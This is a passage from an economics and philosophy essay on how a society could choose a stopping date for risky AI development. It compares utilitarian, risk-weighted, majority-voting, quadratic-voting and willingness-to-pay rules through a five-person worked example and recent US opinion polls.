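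An AI catastrophe doesn't fit this proof, because the risks are not independent and everyone's risk is already equal. But the conflict returns when society compares a risk to everyone with harm to a few. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) shows that the utilitarian rule and the plain ex ante and ex post prioritarian rules give the same result whether or not deaths occur together, as long as each person's risk stays the same. For the five identical people, all three rules therefore equate the certain death of one with a 20% chance of losing everyone, as Harsanyi's argument does. Fleurbaey's rule with the square root would allow up to a 36% chance of losing all five to avoid the certain death of one.

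Probably few people would accept that trade if the five were all of humanity. Fleurbaey suggests that people want to avoid catastrophes because they fear that one generation's disaster will endanger the next. He says his rule deals with this by including future generations in the population. But his model, like Harsanyi's theorem, assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, so this reply doesn't cover extinction.

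A rule can also give extra weight to shared deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe one from Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* For two people, the value of an outcome is

u₁ + u₂ − ε · u₁ · u₂.

If ε is positive, one person's survival adds less when the other is also alive, so losing both is worse than twice the loss of one. For five people, the rule multiplies the five terms 1 − εuᵢ, subtracts the product from 1 and divides the result by ε. With ε at 0.01, an 18% chance of losing all five identical people is as bad as the certain loss of one. The utilitarian figure is only slightly higher, at 20%. Yet the best date for Ana and the others falls from 30 years to 13, because the rule also gives less value to gains that everyone receives together. The rule also violates the Pareto principle, since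 the five identical people who want 40 years would get 23.

It is doubtful that the public shares this aversion. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that a majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person to a small independent risk for everyone. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants approved of sacrificing one person in a group of 100, but in a later replication 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk. Of the 19 results in their review, 13 showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed aversion and three were mixed. In a study of the London Underground, for example, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite.

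Some of these answers may reflect a failure to grasp large numbers. Rheinberger and Treich discuss evidence that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, so a disaster that kills 1,000 may not feel ten times as bad as one that kills 100. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 people. The studies are good evidence against a general public demand for extra protection from large accidents, but they hardly test how people feel about a catastrophe with no survivors.

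## When people give extra weight to the worst outcome

Ana and the others have so far weighted every outcome by its probability. People who do this can still be very cautious, but only because extra consumption adds little to their utility compared with staying alive. Many people also seem to be cautious because they give bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies.

The best-known evidence that people give extra weight to the worst outcome comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) describes the first as a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain $1 million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and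 most people prefer the chance of $5 million. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that such preferences can be rational. The theory in Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, ranks a gamble's possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and values the gamble at

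REU = u₁ + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The risk function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit that comes only in the better half of cases gets a weight of a quarter.

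In Buchak's example, a person chooses between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up whose utility could be 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the dull job's. With the squared function, its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so the person keeps the dull job. They choose it because they care more about how bad the bad cases are, not because they have misjudged any probability, and Buchak considers this rationally permissible.

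A stopping date has only two outcomes, death with a utility of zero and survival with a utility of v + gT. If the five people square the probability of survival, each of them chooses the T that maximises

exp(−2δT) · (v + gT).

Squaring thus has the same effect as doubling the hazard rate. It changes the condition for the best date from v + gT = 10 to v + gT = 5, and only Ana can meet the new condition after a positive number of years.

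| Person | v | Ideal date, expected utility | Ideal date, survival probability squared | Tolerance for a one-off doubling, expected utility | Tolerance, survival probability squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 70 years | 20 years | 18.8% | 9.9% |
| Ben | 5 | 50 years | 0 years | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Carla | 6 | 40 years | 0 years | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| David | 8 | 20 years | 0 years | 8.0% | 4.1% |
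| Elif | 13 | 0 years | 0 years | 5.1% | 2.6% |

The tolerances roughly halve, but four of the five people now want no AI at all.

In a survey that offers only gambles between death and a richer life, this caution would look like a higher v, just as Carla's doubling of small probabilities did. Maximising s² · u, where s is the chance of survival, leads to the same choices as maximising s · √u, so a cautious Carla looks like someone with a v of 12. A gamble with no risk of death would tell them apart. The person with the higher v would value a coin toss between no change and a doubling of consumption as much as a certain rise of about 41%, while the cautious Carla would value it as much as a certain rise of only 19%.

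### Deferring to the cautious

If people can reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, someone who chooses for others needs to know which attitude to use. Buchak starts with an acquaintance who has hurt a shoulder, when you don't know whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice is fairly safe either way. Buchak thinks you should choose ice, whatever you would do for yourself. Choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream for the same person is different, because neither flavour is the default.

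Buchak concludes that we should follow a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The reason is that we owe a stronger justification to anyone who ends up badly off because of our choice than to someone who ends up well off. Never leaving home for fear of an accident is too cautious to be reasonable. Mogensen reports that Buchak later suggested the limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. If r is a power of p, the exponent at that limit is about 2.6, and even Ana would want less than nine years of AI.

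Buchak's 2017 paper applies this principle to inequality. Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, her decision-makers have an equal chance of being each member of society, but they maximise risk-weighted expected utility with the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable. They therefore weight people by rank, giving more weight to the worse off. Fleurbaey also describes rank-weighted rules of this kind.

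Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain, and the best date depends heavily on how one extends the argument to risky ones. With r(p) = p², the weights are 36% for Ana, 28% for Ben, 20% for Carla, 12% for David and 4% for Elif. If society uses these weights only to combine people's utilities within each outcome, the weighted average of v is 5.16 and the best date is 48 years, because Ana and Ben count for more. But people behind the veil also don't know whether they will survive. If they apply the squared function to the whole gamble, the condition becomes 5.16 + gT = 5, and AI never starts.

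*Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that the veil leads to a particular way of handling uncertain policies, which can overrule the unanimous preferences of rational people. For example, five people like Carla who all weight outcomes by their probability would all want 40 years, but a cautious decision-maker behind the veil would give them none. This approach can also choose policies that are sure to produce a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the earlier assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

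Richard Pettigrew accepts that caution deserves extra weight but thinks Buchak gives it too much. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes eight hikers roped together, whose leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If the leader falls, everyone falls. Five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. But if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, that person could hardly complain that we took it. Similarly, a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think they are too dangerous. Pettigrew therefore suggests a weighted average of everyone's risk functions that gives more weight to the more cautious ones.

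Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the hiking case differently. On their account, the leader should turn back because of a duty not to risk serious harm to people who haven't consented to it. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that this duty exists, only that it fits people's intuitions better. If they are right, the hiking case is not evidence for giving cautious attitudes extra weight. It doesn't support going ahead with AI either, since Elif hasn't consented to the risk of a catastrophe.

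### Expected utility for society

Society could also use expected utility, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, even if its members do not. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that if people's attitudes to risk are only personal judgments about how to pursue their goals, and not part of what is good for them, we have little reason to copy those attitudes when we choose for others. But they make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives, which seems to cover a government that sets the pace of AI.

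Mogensen shows that following people's attitudes to risk can prevent a gain in total welfare. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both square the probability of getting 11, so each values the toss at 2.75 and refuses it, although it is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11. A planner who cares only about total welfare has to overrule them. Mogensen concludes that real respect for people's attitudes to risk conflicts with judging policies only by how good their outcomes are.

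This conflict arises because one person wins when the other loses, which isn't the case in a catastrophe that kills everyone. There, if all five people have the same risk function, adding up their individual valuations gives the same result as applying that function to their total utility. The expected-utility planner is now the one that is hard to defend, because it can choose a later date than anyone wants. If all five square the survival probability, the planner still chooses 30 years, while Ana wants 20 and the others want none.

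When attitudes differ, the method of combining them matters again. Suppose only one of the five squares the survival probability.

| How society treats the cautious member | Best date |
|---|---|
| Uses expected utility for everyone | 30 years |
| Adds up individual valuations, if the cautious member is Ana | 20 years |
| Averages the five risk functions | 15 years |
| Averages them, counting the cautious one twice | 6 years |
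| Adds up individual valuations, if the cautious member is Elif | 5 years |
| Applies the cautious function to everyone | 0 years |

Averaging the functions, as Pettigrew suggests, gives the same date no matter who the cautious person is. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes requires adding up their individual valuations instead, so that each person's caution applies to their own prospects. Elif's caution then has more effect than Ana's because Elif has more utility to lose.

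### An observer who cares who bears the risk

Risk attitudes can also affect the social rule when everyone maximises expected utility. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, return to Harsanyi's impartial observer. They distinguish the imaginary lottery over identities ("accidents of birth") from the real risks that people face in their lives ("life chances"). Individuals obey the expected-utility axioms for life chances. The observer obeys the key axiom, independence, only for accidents of birth, and when imagining being Elif for certain, adopts Elif's preferences. If, in addition, no policy is better for some people without being worse for others, the observer must maximise

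V = Σ zᵢ · φᵢ(Uᵢ),

where zᵢ is the chance of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility and φᵢ is an increasing function that can differ from person to person.

The shape of these functions depends on two further judgments. Grant and colleagues prove that every φ is concave (flatter as utility rises) exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. Such an observer cares about fair chances, as Diamond did, and the ex ante prioritarian rule reflects this preference. All the φ functions can be the same exactly when the observer doesn't mind who faces a given kind of risk. Harsanyi's sum follows only if the observer treats accidents of birth and life chances as equivalent, which rules out both concerns.

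Differing attitudes to risk alter the rule. Suppose that Carla and Elif would be equally well off in every certain outcome, with a welfare of 6 today, but Elif is more averse to risk. Carla's expected utility is her chance of survival times her welfare, s · w, and Elif's is s · √w. The observer has to square Elif's expected utility, which makes it s² · w, so that certain outcomes have the same value for both women. For a society of these two, the best date is about 7.5 years. If Elif shared Carla's attitude, it would be 40 years.

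This approach treats Elif more carefully than Harsanyi's does, because it separates how well off she is from how much she dislikes gambling. But the observer needs to know both, and can't tell them apart from choices between gambles. Grant and colleagues also point out that observers who agree about everyone's welfare can still disagree about policy, because they may have different attitudes to the lottery over identities.

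### When extinction is not the worst outcome

In the five-person example, extra weight on the worst outcome always counts against AI, because the worst outcome is extinction. Pettigrew considers a future worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. Pettigrew gives this future a utility of −10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 10 million, and gives an equally long future of great happiness a utility of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 100,000. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1% and a utility close to zero by comparison, and a middling future has the remaining probability.

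Suppose a donation could lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, making all the other futures proportionally more likely. Its expected benefit is about a billion years of very happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 0.00000003 and the miserable one about 0.00000015. The misery counts nearly five times as much as the happiness, so under this weighting it would be better to make extinction more likely. This function is moderately cautious, treating a coin toss for 100 units of utility as worth about 35 units for certain.

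Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to the view that protecting the long-term future should be a top priority, and is undecided about what to conclude. The result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends on how good the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements made that future a few times better, the result would reverse at an exponent of 1.5, but at 1.6 it would hold even if the future were eight times better.

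Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that anyone worried about a miserable future should try to prevent that future directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the probability of misery equally, the one that makes happy or middling futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that people are unlikely to agree to extinction, so attempts to bring it about could cause great suffering. This convincingly answers the practical conclusion, but a cautious person may still have less reason to prevent extinction than expected utility implies.

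The appeal to future people's attitudes has a further problem, because our choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a cautious child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a bold child later, whose life is sure to be satisfactory. Either choice is wrong by the standards of the child it produces, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours having a child now.

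Mogensen objects that a person who might never exist has no risk-weighted expected utility. One can calculate it separately for each possible population and then combine the results, but in Mogensen's example this lowers a policy's value from 6.67 to 4.55 just because one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living. These objections don't apply to the attitudes of people already alive, so they weaken the case for deferring to Elif less than they weaken the case for deferring to her great-grandchildren.

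### Unknown probabilities

Everyone in the example knows that the hazard rate is 1%. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Such a person will accept less risk from AI when nobody can say exactly how large the risk is.

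Suppose Carla weights outcomes by their probability and learns only that the risk from a one-off doubling of consumption is between 5% and 15%. If she treats this as a 10% risk, she accepts, since her limit is 10.4%. If she is so averse to ambiguity that she plans for a 15% risk, she refuses. The effect on her stopping date is larger. Suppose the hazard rate is either 0.5% or 1.5% a year, with equal chances, and she cannot learn which. If she maximises expected utility, she stops after about 56 years rather than her usual 40, because long programmes are much safer if the lower rate is correct. If she plans for the higher rate, she stops in less than 7 years.

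Ambiguity aversion favours halting early only if the risks of halting are better known than those of continuing. If nobody knows how likely a society without advanced AI is to succumb to some other danger, ambiguity aversion also counts against halting.

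## Majority voting and the strength of preferences

Majority voting uses only each person's ranking of the options, so its result does not depend on the scale we use for utility. For the five people, it leads to 40 years of AI development, ten years more than the utilitarian rule does.

### The median date

The economist Duncan Black (1948) studied committees that choose between motions arranged along a line, such as different amounts of spending. He assumed that each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the member has one favourite point and likes motions less and less as they get further from it in either direction. If the number of members is odd, the middle favourite wins a majority against every other motion. This is the median-voter theorem.

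Stopping dates lie along a line, so the theorem applies if each person's preferences have a single peak. With log utility, the expected utility of stopping after T years is exp(−δT) · (v + gT), and its slope is

exp(−δT) · [g − δ(v + gT)].

The first factor is always positive. The expression in brackets falls as T rises, so it can change sign only once, from positive to negative. Expected utility therefore rises to a single peak at T = 1/δ − v/g and then falls. For Elif, whose v is above 10, expected utility falls from the start. The argument also works for other utility functions as long as v rises with consumption, as it does in the cases Jones considers.

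The five ideal dates are 70, 50, 40, 20 and 0 years. In a vote between 40 years and any later date, Carla, David and Elif choose 40, because the later date is further past their ideal dates. In a vote between 40 years and any earlier date, Ana, Ben and Carla choose 40, because the earlier date falls further short of theirs. So 40 years, which carries a 33% risk of catastrophe, beats every other date. Society gets the same result if it votes each year on whether to continue. David joins Elif in voting no after year 20, and Carla gives them a majority at year 40.

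Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that must work for any set of preferences, and single-peaked preferences are a special case. But preferences about AI may not always be single-peaked. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that later technology could protect people from the dangers of earlier technology. Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year for the first 20 years and 0.1% after that. Carla's expected utility would then fall from 6 to 5.4 by year 20 and climb to 6.6 by year 40. She would most prefer to continue to year 40, then never to start, and would least prefer to stop at year 20. If enough people's preferences have two peaks like this, there may be no date that beats all the others.

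### What a vote ignores

The utilitarian date is 100 years minus ten times the mean of v, and the majority's date is 100 years minus ten times the median. The mean is 7 and the median is 6, so the dates are ten years apart. The difference is due to Elif's v of 13. If it were 8, the mean would also be 6 and both rules would give 40 years.

When the five choose between 30 and 40 years, Carla casts the deciding vote for the later date, although she is almost indifferent. Her expected utility differs by only 0.04 between the two dates, while Elif's differs by 0.46.

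The gap could be much wider in a real population. Suppose thirteen people in a group of fourteen each have a v of 5.5 and the other has a v of about 69. The majority wants 45 years of AI, but that one person can stop a utilitarian from ever starting it.

This doesn't prove that majorities take too much risk, because the majority stops too early on the scale where being alive today counts equally for everyone. The utilitarian date on that scale is 44.6 years.

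A vote can also go against AI because of who receives the gains. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 25% growth and the other three get none. Average growth is still 10%, so with log utility the total utility for any date is unchanged and the utilitarian date is still 30 years. Ana now wants 88 years and Ben wants 80. Carla, David and Elif, who form a majority, want no AI at all because they would bear the risk without any gain.

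If Ana, Ben and Carla instead share all the growth equally, at about 16.7% each, the majority's date rises to 64 years, with a 47% risk of catastrophe. The utilitarian date is again 30 years. A majority can therefore block a programme that would raise total welfare, or impose one on a minority who bear the risk and get none of the growth.

In the first case, the three who vote no have a reasonable complaint, since the utilitarian plan gives them a 26% chance of death with no benefit. But their refusal also prevents a large gain. After 30 years, Ana and Ben would each consume about 1,800 times as much as today. If all five shared this consumption equally, even Elif would prefer the 30-year programme to never starting. Ana and Ben could win Carla's vote by giving her about 0.2% of their consumption.

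### Honest answers

Under the utilitarian rule, Elif can prevent AI development by reporting an exaggerated v, such as 33 instead of 13. Ana, Ben and Carla could respond by claiming a v of zero, which would bring the date back up to 18 years, but Elif could then claim 42 and return it to zero. Cautious people have an advantage because v has no upper limit, whereas someone who values life at all cannot plausibly claim a v below zero.

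The same lie has no effect on the median. Elif's ideal date is zero whether her v is 13 or 33, so 40 years is still in the middle. She could move the median only by claiming to want more than 40 years, which would make the result worse for her. Ana and Ben want more than 40 years and could move the median only by claiming to want less, which would make the result worse for them too. Carla already gets the date she wants.

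A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by lying. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that use only each person's favourite option, treat everyone alike and never choose an option that everyone likes less than another. He showed that when preferences are single-peaked, the strategy-proof rules of this kind all choose a median, though some add phantom voters, which are fixed ballots that belong to no real voter. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results that also cover cases where only some points on the line are available, such as a ballot with a few fixed dates.

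Phantom voters let a society be more cautious without encouraging people to lie. With five real voters, there are four phantoms. If two phantoms are set at zero years and two at 100, they cancel out and the result is 40. If three are set at zero and one at 100, the middle of the nine ballots is David's 20 years, so AI development may continue only while at least four of the five real voters support it. If all four are set at zero, the result is Elif's choice.

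A society could even place a phantom at 30 years and reproduce the utilitarian date, but only if it already knew that date. The phantoms don't move when someone's preferences become stronger. Averaging the five ideal dates would take more account of people at the extremes and give 36 years. But then David, who wants 20, could claim to want zero and bring the average down to 32.

### When majority rule is efficient

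*The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (Bowen, 1943) considers how well voting chooses the amount of a public good. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom, 1981) restates Bowen's result that a majority chooses an efficient amount if everyone pays the same share of the tax and people's marginal rates of substitution are spread symmetrically around the middle. Here, a person's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of money they would give up for a little more of the good. An outcome is efficient if no change, including payments between people, could benefit someone without harming anyone else.

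The five people don't meet the symmetry condition. At 40 years, Ana would give up about 3% of her consumption to avoid stopping a year earlier, Ben would give up 1%, and Carla almost nothing. David would give up 2%, and Elif 7%, to stop a year earlier. Since they all consume the same amount, David and Elif could compensate the others for the lost year and still be better off. If David's v were 7 and Elif's were 9, the five values would be symmetrical around Carla's, and no such bargain would be possible.

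Bergstrom adds that majority voting is inefficient if incomes are spread asymmetrically, even when people have identical preferences and pay equal taxes. Most countries have many people with modest incomes and a few with very high ones. Under Jones's utility functions, the rich also have a higher v, so they would likely pay far more than the median amount for safety.

Bergstrom's remedy lets tax rates depend on income and other things a government can observe, so that a majority vote gives an efficient result in certain kinds of society. He calls this a pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person pays a personal price that makes everybody want the same amount of the good.

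The equivalent for AI would be to divide the growth so that everybody wants the same date. If growth is 4.3% for Ana, 7.1% for Ben, 8.6% for Carla, 11.4% for David and 18.6% for Elif, the average is still 10% and all five want 30 years. The largest gains go to the people who have the most to lose. A government can't observe v, and people would exaggerate it if larger gains depended on it, so in practice the shares would have to be based on something like age or income.

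### Several issues at once

When the gains are shared, people vote on payments as well as a stopping date, so the median-voter theorem no longer applies. The table gives each person's expected utility under three plans that combine the two.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 years, no payments | 4.69 | 6.03 | 6.70 | 8.04 | 11.40 |
| B: 20 years; David and Elif each give Carla 12% of their consumption | 4.09 | 5.73 | 6.73 | 8.08 | 12.18 |
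| C: 45 years; Ana and Ben each give Carla 5% of theirs | 4.75 | 6.02 | 6.76 | 7.97 | 11.16 |

Carla, David and Elif prefer plan B to plan A. Ana, Ben and Carla prefer C to B. But Ben, David and Elif prefer A to C, so each plan loses to another by three votes to two. If society votes on two plans first and then votes between the winner and the third plan, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the date.

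Cycles like this are common in theory. In the 1970s, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that with two or more issues there is usually no policy that beats every other in a majority vote, and that a series of such votes can lead to almost any policy. Requiring a larger majority makes the outcome more stable. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are spread, no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the policy the average voter likes best.

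Society could also vote on each issue separately and take the median each time. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its analysis of strategy-proof rules to several issues, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another. Preferences about the pace of AI and the division of its gains aren't separable. Carla, for example, wants 40 years at 10% growth, but none if all the growth goes to other people.

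### Paying for votes

The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed the theory of quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel. Each voter may buy several votes, and n votes cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The voters' payments go back to the group in equal shares.

The square matters because of how people decide when to stop buying. Suppose a victory is worth x credits to a voter, who thinks that each extra vote raises the chance of victory by q. The voter gains q · x from one more vote. Since n votes cost n², the next one costs roughly 2n, so the voter stops at

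n = q · x / 2.

The number of votes a person buys is therefore proportional to how much they care. If every vote cost the same, the person who cared most would keep buying after everyone else had stopped. Under quadratic pricing, the side with the greater total value wins, provided that everyone has the same estimate of q.

Suppose each person choosing between 30 and 40 years buys one vote for every 0.05 of expected utility at stake, rounded to a whole number of votes.

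| Person | Prefers | Expected utility at stake | Votes | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 years | 0.25 | 5 | 25 |
| Ben | 40 years | 0.11 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 40 years | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| David | 30 years | 0.11 | 2 | 4 |
| Elif | 30 years | 0.46 | 9 | 81 |

The earlier date wins by 11 votes to 8. Exaggerating now uses up credits, since Elif would have to spend 400 of them to cast 20 votes.

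This agrees with the utilitarian rule because all five have the same consumption, so a credit is worth the same utility to each of them. If Ana were ten times as rich and still had a v of 3, spending a credit would lower her utility by only a tenth as much. She would buy about 50 votes, and the later date would win easily.

To prevent this, a society can give everyone the same number of artificial credits to spend across several issues. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version of this method, with 100 tokens each, to rank spending bills. The trial showed that legislators can use the method, but not whether the ranking was right, because nobody had another measure of how much each bill mattered to them. How many credits people spend on an issue also depends on what else is on the ballot. Elif would spend more on AI if she cared less about the other issues. As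 with the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism, whoever draws up the list of options affects the result.

Collusion is harder to prevent, because a large number of votes takes fewer credits when several people split the votes among themselves. If Ana, Ben and Carla agree to cast four votes each, they spend 48 credits between them instead of 30 and win by 12 votes to 11. Someone who can vote under ten false names can buy ten votes for 10 credits instead of 100.

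Lalley and Weyl proved that quadratic voting comes close to choosing the option with the highest total value when the electorate is large. Their proof assumes that voters act independently and that there is a limit to how strongly anyone can feel, but people who refuse every risk of extinction have no such limit. In a country of millions, each vote also has a tiny chance of changing the result, so people may buy votes to express a view or do their duty, and the amounts they spend may be a poor measure of what is at stake for them.

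### Polls on the pace of AI

Polls, like ballots, count everyone equally, and recent US polls show majorities for slower AI development and more regulation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think so. The exact national split in the table comes from another article on the same poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents a choice of policies. The other two polls in the table are Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on regulation, and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, on a pause.

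| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | Stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
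| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 US adults | Should there be a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | In favour 67%, opposed 16%, not sure 17% |

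The Quinnipiac question comes closest to a vote on options ordered along a line. Only 30% would stop, but 77% would either stop or slow down, so the median respondent wants to slow down, which is consistent with the CBS News poll.

Single questions about a pause are harder to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but its figure for a pause is close to Verasight's.

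Another campaigning organisation, the AI Policy Institute, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, which is how Black's committee decides. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety standards beat every alternative offered, and the option of having no regulation lost every comparison. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the sample as 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June. The result suggests there was no cycle at the top of this list, though the institute chose which policies to include.

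Governments don't necessarily follow such majorities. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of competition with China. Elections also cover many issues besides the pace of AI, and voters may see little difference between the parties on that issue. In Labow's figures, 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

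### Why "slower" is not a level of risk

A majority for a slower pace shows only that the median person's ideal is below the present pace. If the five-person society were on course for 60 years of AI development, four of them would call that too much. If it were on course for 45 years, three of them would. We couldn't tell from either result that the median person's ideal is 40 years.

Respondents may also disagree about how much they would benefit from AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Someone who expects no gain from AI will want to halt it even if their v is as low as Ana's. This may also be why 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", since many of them may not have seen slower development as a drawback.

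People polled about AI risk may not have extinction in mind. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

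Slowing down can also make AI safer without giving up its benefits, so it appeals even to bold people. Suppose Ana has 40 years left to live, and AI would double her consumption when it arrives but also carry a 10% risk of catastrophe at that moment. She would happily wait two years to halve the risk. In a poll, her answer would look the same as Elif's.

Pollsters could find the median date by asking different groups about different stopping dates and looking for the date at which support and opposition are equal. They wouldn't need to know v, because each answer would combine a person's risk tolerance with their beliefs about the dangers and gains. In Noetel's Australian survey, which stated both a risk and a gain, the median accepted risk was about 1% or lower.

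## Adding up willingness to pay

Government economists usually estimate what people would pay for the extra safety from a rule, add up the amounts and compare the total with the cost, rather than putting the rule to a vote. This method gives the utilitarian date of 30 years if all five people consume the same amount, but otherwise the date depends on which of them are rich.

### The Samuelson rule

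The risk of an AI catastrophe is a public bad, a harm that everybody in a society bears if anybody does. Reducing it benefits everyone, so the reduction is worth its cost if the amounts they would all pay add up to that cost. The economist Paul Samuelson put this idea in mathematical form in 1954, but traced it to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. *Public Goods and Private Goods* illustrates it with Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. The flat is the right size when the amounts they would each pay for a little more space add up to the cost of that space.

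To derive the rule for AI, suppose a planner chooses the stopping date and can also divide total consumption, C, in any way. The planner makes Ana as well off as possible without letting anyone else fall below a given expected utility. Let s = exp(−δT) be the chance of survival, λ the value to the planner of one more unit of consumption, and μᵢ the weight that the planner must give to person i to keep them at their level. At the best plan, an extra unit of consumption is equally valuable whoever gets it:

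μᵢ · s · uᵢ′(cᵢ) = λ.

The loss from a little more AI development must also equal the gain:

δ · s · Σ μᵢ · uᵢ(cᵢ) = λ · g · C.

Replacing μᵢ · s with λ/uᵢ′(cᵢ) removes the weights, and λ cancels out:

δ · Σ uᵢ(cᵢ)/uᵢ′(cᵢ) = g · C.

This is the Samuelson rule for a shared risk. Each term on the left, multiplied by δ, is the amount one person would pay to avoid another year's risk. The right-hand side is everyone's total money gain from another year's growth. All these amounts are yearly payments for life. Development should continue while the total gain exceeds the total amount people would pay to avoid the risk.

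Since uᵢ/uᵢ′ equals a person's v times their consumption, dividing by C gives Jones's condition again, with v replaced by its consumption-weighted average. Someone who consumes four times as much as Ana gets four times her weight in this average. With log utility and the same growth rate for everyone, the date is 100 years minus ten times the weighted average of today's v.

### The same attitudes with different fortunes

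Suppose Ana and Ben each consume 1 unit, Carla and David 2, and Elif 4. The weighted average of v is 8.8, so AI stops after 12 years, with an 11% risk of catastrophe. The table shows what one more year would mean to each person at that point, scaled so that Ana's consumption is then 100.

| Person | Consumption | Would pay to avoid the year's risk | Gain from the year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
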